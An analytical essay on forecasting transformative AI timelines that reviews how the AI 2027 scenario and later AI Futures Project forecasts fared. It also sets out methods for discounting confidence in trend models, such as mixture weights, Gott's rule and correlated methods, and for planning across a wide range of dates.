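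For each quantity, they estimated how fast it was changing in reality relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means the same change takes twice as long. OpenAI's valuation, for instance, was $300 billion when the scenario was published. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, which gives a pace of roughly a third.

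Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions by category and got a pace of 58–66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. They considered the mean (75%) and median (84%) of the individual predictions less informative. By July 2026, further data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

Several of the misses were measurement errors. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with the scenario, but that curve contained a mistake. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model the forecasters had used. AI's contribution to research was behind schedule mainly because they had overestimated it at the start. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, they had started from the correct score, 72%, and expected 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached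 74.5%.

If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This projection assumes that the scenario overestimates the speed of progress by the same proportion before and after AI takes over the research. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training computation and staff to slow, so they adjusted the dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

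### Four forecasts in eleven months

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has revised its dates several times since. The last row of the table also uses a different milestone. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, because the company would rather have only AIs doing its research than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

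| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December dates, which came from a new model based on METR's time horizons, were later than the scenario's. The lower estimate of how much AI helped with research in early 2025 would also imply a later date, since it means weaker research feedback.

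*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April move. METR had released its new task suite, and new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens each remaining doubling by six weeks. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The faster doubling time is based on data, while the lower threshold is a judgment about what a score would mean, which is step 4 of the basic argument.

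In August the group added two methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version of the second. Let U be the speed-up today, V the speed-up that an automated coder would provide, and d the time in which U − 1 doubles. Then

wait = d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, V = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. But U is very uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With everything else fixed, a U of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and a U of 4 moves it to September 2027.

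All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because each method assumes that fast growth in some quantity over the same few years will continue.

The November move followed METR's report on Anthropic, whose figures imply that AI has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was about the end of 2028. All of them now think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

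### Dates for different things

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster forecasts it in 2047. To meet the panel's definition, a commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A superhuman AI researcher could exist years before any system met that definition.

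The panel's forecast is also for when most panellists will agree that such a system exists, and the 2050 date assumes that this happens before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the panel's answer implies a probability of only about 40% (half of 80%) by 2050.

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a milestone much closer to the panel's. Half of the respondents to the 2025 survey expected "High-Level Machine Intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. This apparently includes physical work, so it is harder to achieve than the panel's version. Most of those respondents came through an AI newsletter and its social media account, and the difference between 2030 and 2050 has more to do with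 who answered than with what they were predicting.

### Is frequent revision a good sign?

Forecasters' overconfidence is sometimes visible before any results are in. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. Many of the forecasts required a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that, for the share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming competition, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them, although readers could have entered 0 to 100%. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected dramatic progress and among those who expected very little.

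If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth only half the time would need to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it nine times in ten. Carlini's readers weren't professional forecasters, but professionals also disagree about how wide a range should be. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, even though the two share a model and most of their data.

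Forecasters who keep moving their dates may be updating properly, or they may have claimed too much confidence to begin with. They should change their minds when they learn something, and the group had said its dates would move in both directions. In 2025 it moved them later, and its next three revisions moved them earlier. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern isn't suspicious.

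Calibration also limits how much forecasters should change their probabilities on average. If a forecaster initially gives probability p that something happens by a fixed date, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the question resolves. That is never more than 0.25. In December, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by late 2029. His August range implies a little under 90% for the same date. He moved about 0.4 in two steps, so the squares add up to between 0.08 and 0.16, which is a good part of the 0.25 expected by resolution but still below it.

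The model itself did worse. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. If METR is right, that happened. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason and reached no firm conclusion. One of their new estimates keeps only the model's simulated futures in which the speed-up does reach 1.7, and it gives a median of February 2027. But when a model makes the observed result so unlikely, the model is usually wrong, so its few matching futures are a poor basis for a precise date.

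So Kokotajlo's medians are consistent with honest updating, but the forecasting model's distribution should have been wider. It also matters whether a date moved because new AI models provided evidence about the world or because the forecaster changed the method, such as by correcting a graph, using a different task suite or setting a new threshold. A forecaster who keeps changing the method should have had a wider distribution from the start.

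### Why a good year is weak evidence

Suppose one forecaster thinks time horizons will keep doubling every four months until they reach a working year. Another agrees about the next two years but expects progress to stall when AI has to choose its own research questions. If both give an 80% chance to the score that models reach next year, that score won't be evidence for one view over the other.

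In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks to humanity by 2100. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected High-Level Machine Intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Lifland's and Erdil's timelines differ by decades, and according to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores mean, a disagreement that accurate forecasts of the scores cannot settle.

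Skill at one kind of forecasting question may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how the winner would affect the stock market, and those systems did significantly worse. Forecasting transformative AI involves many conditional questions, because it depends on what will happen once AI does most of the research.

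This has already happened to the AI Futures Project. In August it found reality moving at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace, a respectable result for a scenario that many people had thought extreme. Less than three months later, its model failed on research feedback, the process that is supposed to make 2027 unlike 2025. Nothing in the grades for 2025 pointed to this failure, because they mostly measured progress that people were still making themselves.

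A better test is a forecast whose period included a change in how people build AI, but few such forecasts exist. The 2021 forecast for MATH, the pre-2010 trend in training computation and the line fitted to models from before September 2024 were all too slow, though the last only slightly. In each case, however, human researchers brought about the change.

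## Working out how much confidence to take away

Nobody has yet been able to check an AI forecast against a period in which AI did most of the research, so forecasters can't use past results to calculate the probability that a trend forecast will remain accurate in such a period. They have to estimate that probability themselves and combine it with the forecast, so that their doubts change the final number by the right amount.

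### What a trend model's 80% means

Suppose a trend model gives an 80% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. That figure assumes that the trend continues, the scores keep their meaning and the threshold is in the right place. It doesn't account for the chance that one of these assumptions is false, even if the forecaster has treated the noise in her data carefully.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about calculations of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. When physicists put such a risk at one in a billion, that is the risk if their argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the physicists'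 figure.

For a timeline, the same reasoning gives

P(by T) = w × P(by T if the trend model applies) + (1 − w) × P(by T under the fallback distribution)

Here w is the probability that the trend model applies, and the fallback distribution is the timeline the forecaster would hold if it didn't. The table uses invented figures of 80% by 2030 from the trend and 15% from the fallback.

| w | Trend's share | Fallback's share | Chance by 2030 |
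|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 1.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 10.5% | 34.5% |

Ord and colleagues thought this correction hardly mattered for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. They were thinking of arguments with perhaps a one in a thousand chance of failing. A trend in AI could easily have a one in three chance of failing, which would make the correction large.

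To estimate w, it helps to take the argument apart. Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply together the chances that each is good enough. A trend forecast can be split at its three uncertain steps:

w = P(trend continues) × P(scores keep their meaning, if it does) × P(threshold is right, if both hold)

With invented values of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.9, w is 0.54. None of these doubts is severe, but together they leave the forecast only slightly more likely than not to apply. The "if" clauses matter because the doubts may not be independent. For example, if companies keep the trend going by training on tasks that look like the tests, the trend's continuation is a reason to think the scores have lost some of their meaning.

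The forecaster doesn't need to know w exactly. If she thinks 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely, she can average their results in the table, 73.5% and 34.5%, to get 54%, the same as for a w of 0.6. Leaving w out is the same as setting it to 1, which she can be sure is too high.

The fallback distribution is harder to choose. It should be higher than Davidson's estimate for an outsider who knows only how much effort has gone into AI, which Karnofsky gives as 8% by 2036. If time horizons stopped growing tomorrow, the systems of 2026 would still exist, and so would the chips, the companies and the researchers looking for another way forward. The choice doesn't change the result much. With w at 0.6, raising the fallback from 15% to 40% raises the total from 54% to 64%.

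The forecaster could also count the same doubt twice. If she has already widened her model's output because she suspects the trend may break, the 80% reflects some of that doubt, and multiplying by w would apply it again. She should apply the formula to the model's output before any such adjustment.

### Failing fast and failing slow

A fallback of 15% treats every failure of the trend as a delay, but models also fail in the other direction. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers understood the physics and had every reason to be careful, and they expected a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, because their model left out the lithium-7 reactions that supplied most of the energy.

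So the forecaster should split her failure cases into those where progress is faster than the trend and those where it is slower. The next table gives the trend a weight of 0.6 and each kind of failure 0.2. All the figures are invented again.

| Milestone reached by the end of | Trend holds | Faster | Slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | 50% | 85% | 10% | 49% |
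| 2030 | 80% | 95% | 15% | 70% |

The doubt hardly moves the median, which stays at about the end of 2028, but it widens the distribution. The chance of a very early arrival rises from 20% to 25%, and the chance that the milestone is still ahead after 2030 rises from 20% to 30%. Someone who put all 0.4 of the failure weight on "slower" would get a 34% chance of arrival by 2028 instead of 49%, and would wrongly conclude that doubt about the trend is itself a reason to expect a later date.

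The change that doubt makes to any one figure is

(weight on faster) × (faster − trend) − (weight on slower) × (trend − slower)

For 2028 this is 0.2 × 35 − 0.2 × 40, or −1 point. For 2030 it is 0.2 × 15 − 0.2 × 65, or −10 points. When the trend already gives 80%, a faster world can add at most 20 points, while a slower one can subtract up to 80. Ord and colleagues likewise note that doubt raises very low probabilities and lowers very high ones. Doubt can therefore reduce confidence most when a forecaster is nearly certain that transformative AI will, or will not, arrive by a given date.

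The median stays the same here only because the two kinds of failure have equal weights and lie about equally far from the trend. If she moved half of the "faster" weight to "slower", the chance by 2028 would fall to 41.5%. The limits on spending, for example, might give her good reason to do this, because they point to a slowdown around 2030, although most of the trend forecasts whose dates have passed underestimated the pace of progress. Any shift in the median comes from what she knows about particular causes, while doubt about whether the future will resemble the present widens her forecast.

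### What the age of a trend can tell

A forecaster with no theory of what drives a trend can still ask how long it has lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule for this in 1993, and he defends it at length in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007). He assumes that the observer hasn't arrived at a special moment. If so, the share of the trend's life that is already over is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A trend that is t years old will last at least another x years if that share is t/(t + x) or less, so

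chance of lasting another x years = t / (t + x)

| Age of the trend | Lasts 2 more years | Lasts 20 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 80% | 29% |
| 3 years | 60% | 13% |

The trend is roughly eight years old if it began with the first GPT models, or three if a new and faster trend began in 2023, the starting year of one of METR's fits. Scott Alexander applies the same rule, which he calls Lindy's law, in his Astral Codex Ten essay on S-curves. He dates the trend from 2019 and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. An end here means any change of shape, so the rule doesn't indicate whether progress would speed up or slow down.

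With 2030 four years away, the rule gives an eight-year-old trend a 67% chance of lasting until then and a three-year-old trend a 43% chance. Multiplying these by the invented values of 0.75 and 0.9 for the other two steps gives a w of 0.45 or 0.29 in the mixture formula. With the single 15% fallback, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is then 44% or 34%. These estimates are slightly too low, because a trend that reaches the milestone in 2028 doesn't need to last until 2030.

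These numbers may be unreliable because Gott's rule assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life. Gott wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict the length of the marriage, since guests come specifically to see its beginning. Forecasters may be in a similar position. Many took up time horizons in 2025, when the chart was new and growth seemed to be accelerating. If that is why they noticed the trend, they didn't observe it at a random moment.

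The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the usual argument for Gott's rule proves much less than Gott claims. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he recalls a bet he proposed using 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old, and by Gott's rule each had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it wouldn't, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before reaching twice their age, so Caves would have won every bet.

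Gott answers that the rule works for a random dog, and that the oldest dogs on a list are special by definition. Caves agrees about the random dog, since about half the dogs in any large group are in the first half of their lives. But this doesn't help an owner who knows her dog's age. An AI forecaster is in the owner's position, because she has one trend and knows roughly how old it is.

For the rule to work at a known age, Caves shows, the thing in question must have no identifiable time scale. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, he puts this as a death rate: the yearly risk of ending must equal 1 divided by the present age. For an eight-year-old trend that is 12.5% a year now, falling to about 6% a year by the time the trend is 16. (Davidson's formula for the years of failed AI research gives the same result when m is 1.)

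A dog doesn't become more likely to survive another year as it ages, and the AI trend may not become more likely to continue as it gets older either. To keep computing power growing at its recent rate, spending on chips has to multiply by about 2.5 each year, which over twenty years would make it about 90 million times larger. If the trend depends on that spending, the 29% in the table is far too high. Over two years, the rule's estimate may instead be too low. According to Alexander, forecasters who study the details think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

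The rule's answer also depends on whether the forecaster measures the trend in doublings or in years. At METR's long-run average of one doubling every 196 days, time horizons doubled about 13 times between 2019 and early 2026. Reaching a working year takes 7 more doublings, so the rule gives 13/20, or 65%. At the four-month doubling rate, those 7 doublings would take another 2.3 years. The trend is 7 years old, so the rule gives 7/9.3, or 75%. The rule doesn't favour either unit, though doublings are the better measure of how much has to stay the same.

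Gott has tested the rule many times. Of the 312 world leaders in power the day he published it in 1993, 295 left office within the range he had given a 95% chance. But those ranges are enormous. He predicted that the musical *Cats*, then nearly 11 years old, would run for between 100 days and 415 more years, and Caves points out that anybody could succeed with limits that wide. A forecaster setting w needs probabilities in the middle, such as 60% or 80%, and these successes hardly test those.

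Gott accepts that more information allows a narrower estimate. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule put his remaining time in office between 3 and 4,953 days. A calculation from the constitution and the fates of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left 2,795 days later. A forecaster can likewise use the rule for a first guess at how long the trend will last, then revise it as she learns about money, chips and research feedback. If her final estimate is far from the first guess, she should be able to say which facts changed it.

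### Methods that fail together

Forecasters often try to raise w by pointing out that several methods agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. On Metaculus, the median for artificial general intelligence went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They argue that a consistent shift across independent methods strengthens the evidence, though all the methods share significant limitations.

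Ord and colleagues note that a further argument makes an error less likely if it is independent of the earlier ones, so that it can still hold when they fail. If three methods each have a 40% chance of being wrong and fail independently, all three are wrong only 0.4³, or about 6%, of the time. But suppose they share an assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, and each also has an independent 14% chance of failing for other reasons. Each method is still wrong about 40% of the time, but all three are wrong together about 30% of the time. Adding more methods that rest on the same assumption can't bring this below 30%.

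The methods used to forecast AI are not fully independent of each other. Computing-based models assume that spending will keep growing and algorithms will keep improving at roughly recent rates, and projections of time horizons assume the same less openly. People who answer surveys or bet in prediction markets have seen the same charts. Sarma and colleagues warn that the companies making the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts too, so the money and the forecasts reinforce each other. They also mention an independent European assessment that reached similar dates by "reviewing the same evidence", so its agreement does not come from separate evidence. Forecasts from many methods also moved earlier in the same few years, which suggests that the same progress moved them.

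The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider is an example of better support. Critics feared that the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues describe an analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano with three stages, each covering the case in which the one before it is wrong. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it probably couldn't shed its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown charged black holes to be harmless. If it could shed its charge, then either it would take longer than the planet's natural life to consume the Earth, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

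An AI forecaster who wants this kind of support needs an argument that would still hold if the trend broke. The argument from the human brain would hold in part, since brains show that general intelligence is physically possible whatever happens to METR's chart. But getting a date from it requires a projection of computing power, which relies on the shared assumption again. Listing the assumptions each method needs is therefore more useful than counting the methods, as is including a shared assumption's chance of failure only once.

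### "The future may differ"

A defender of trend forecasts might reply that the future may differ from the present in ways that matter for every forecast, including a forecast that progress will stall, so this doubt can't count against one in particular. The defender might add that the doubt could never be proved wrong, because if the trend holds for another year, the sceptic can say that the break is still to come.

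The complaint also applies to optimists. When someone points out that no earlier technology has transformed the economy within a few years, or that research usually gets harder as a field matures, a common reply is that AI is different in kind. If that reply rules out every precedent, no evidence from the past can count against a fast forecast.

Bayes's rule makes this complaint precise. Suppose the weights for trend, faster and slower are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and time horizons double only once in the coming year. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that this had a 10% chance if the trend model applied, 2% if progress was going to be faster and 60% if it was going to be slower. Multiplying each weight by its chance and rescaling gives new weights of 0.33, 0.02 and 0.65, and the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 falls from 70% to 38%. The weights change because the observation was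 more likely under some possibilities than others. "The future may differ" is equally compatible with every observation, so its weight would never change.

Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that by their reasoning nobody could safely drop a pencil, because no argument that it is safe is infallible. They reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two doubts cancel. A doubt starts to matter when a mechanism makes one outcome more likely than the other.

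Anyone who argues for less confidence in a forecast should name the difference between the present and the future, explain how it would change the result and in which direction, and identify an observation that would reveal it. The same standard applies to anyone who argues for an earlier date. In the table, only one of the two claims on each side meets this standard.

| Claim | Mechanism | Direction | What would reveal it |
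|---|---|---|---|
| Spending can't keep growing at this rate | Chip purchases approach a tenth of world output | Slower from about 2030 | Computing power grows much less than 3.3 times a year |
| AI speeds up AI research | Better models add to research effort | Faster | Capabilities accelerate while computing and staff grow at the old rates |
| Language models don't really understand anything | None given | Slower | Nothing, if every new success counts as imitation |
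| A superintelligence will get round any bottleneck | None given | Faster | Nothing, until a superintelligence exists |

People who hold the failing claims can repair them by making specific predictions. Someone who doubts that AI understands what it is doing could predict that its success on work that needs judgment will stay flat while its coding scores rise. Someone who expects AI to get around a shortage of chips could predict that each new model will do more research with the same number of chips.

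A claim can meet the standard and still be false. The S-curve forecast by Ge and colleagues, which first appeared as *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), specified a mechanism, a direction and a date for the turning point. A footnote explains that the main goal was to estimate that date rather than to forecast accurately. New models soon scored far above the curve. Because the claim was so specific, it was easy to see that it had failed, and forecasters who had given it some weight knew to stop doing so.

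The standard has a weakness, though, as another of Ord and colleagues' examples shows. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. A critic who could say only that there might be some unknown source of heat would have named no mechanism or observation, but he would have been right, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay. Most of the surprises in the history of AI would also have been hard to name in advance.

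A forecaster should therefore give limited weight to possible failures that nobody has identified. She might reserve a tenth of the total probability for them, split it between faster and slower progress than predicted, and do the same for every forecast of similar length, whether or not she likes its conclusion. Any further reduction in confidence should rest on specific differences that somebody has identified. This rule keeps both sides from citing ignorance to discount forecasts they disagree with more than those they agree with.

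### Planning on a wide range of dates

Wide uncertainty doesn't justify planning for whichever date is most convenient, or waiting until the experts agree. The years in the invented example divide up like this.

| Milestone reached | Trend model alone | With doubt included |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| During 2028 | 30% | 24% |
| 2029 or 2030 | 30% | 21% |
| After 2030 | 20% | 30% |

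A plan built around 2028, the median year, would suit less than a quarter of the possibilities. Waiting for agreement is no better, because the evidence that would settle the date may arrive too late to act on.

Doubt about the trend makes it more valuable to prepare for both early and late arrival. Suppose an emergency measure is useful only if the milestone comes by the end of 2027. Including the doubt raises the chance of that from 20% to 25%, so the measure's expected value rises by a quarter. Suppose also that a slow project, such as training a new generation of specialists, is useful only if the milestone comes after 2030. The chance of that rises from 20% to 30%, so the project's expected value rises by half. Plans tailored to the trend's central dates lose value. A government that cancelled its emergency plans because it had become less sure of its trend model would be overlooking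 the increased chance of early arrival.

How to divide effort between early and late dates depends on more than their probabilities. Institutions would be less prepared for an early arrival, which is a reason to give early dates more effort than their probability alone would justify. Slow projects can have larger effects, since a research field or an organisation keeps growing for years after its founding, and this is a reason to put effort into late dates. Work that is useful whenever the milestone arrives, such as improving security at AI companies, should come first.

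Sarma and colleagues compare planning for transformative AI to defence planning. Governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have grave consequences. The researchers recommend that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Two of the suggested triggers are AI systems completing multiweek software projects by themselves and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine the assumptions behind longer timelines. The researchers also think yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative abilities could appear in the late 2020s.

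Both of those triggers point towards earlier dates, so a planner also needs some that point towards later ones, such as a year in which time horizons double only once, or a fall in spending on chips. For each trigger, she can work out the new weights now, as in the Bayes example, and decide which projects she would start, speed up or drop if it occurred.
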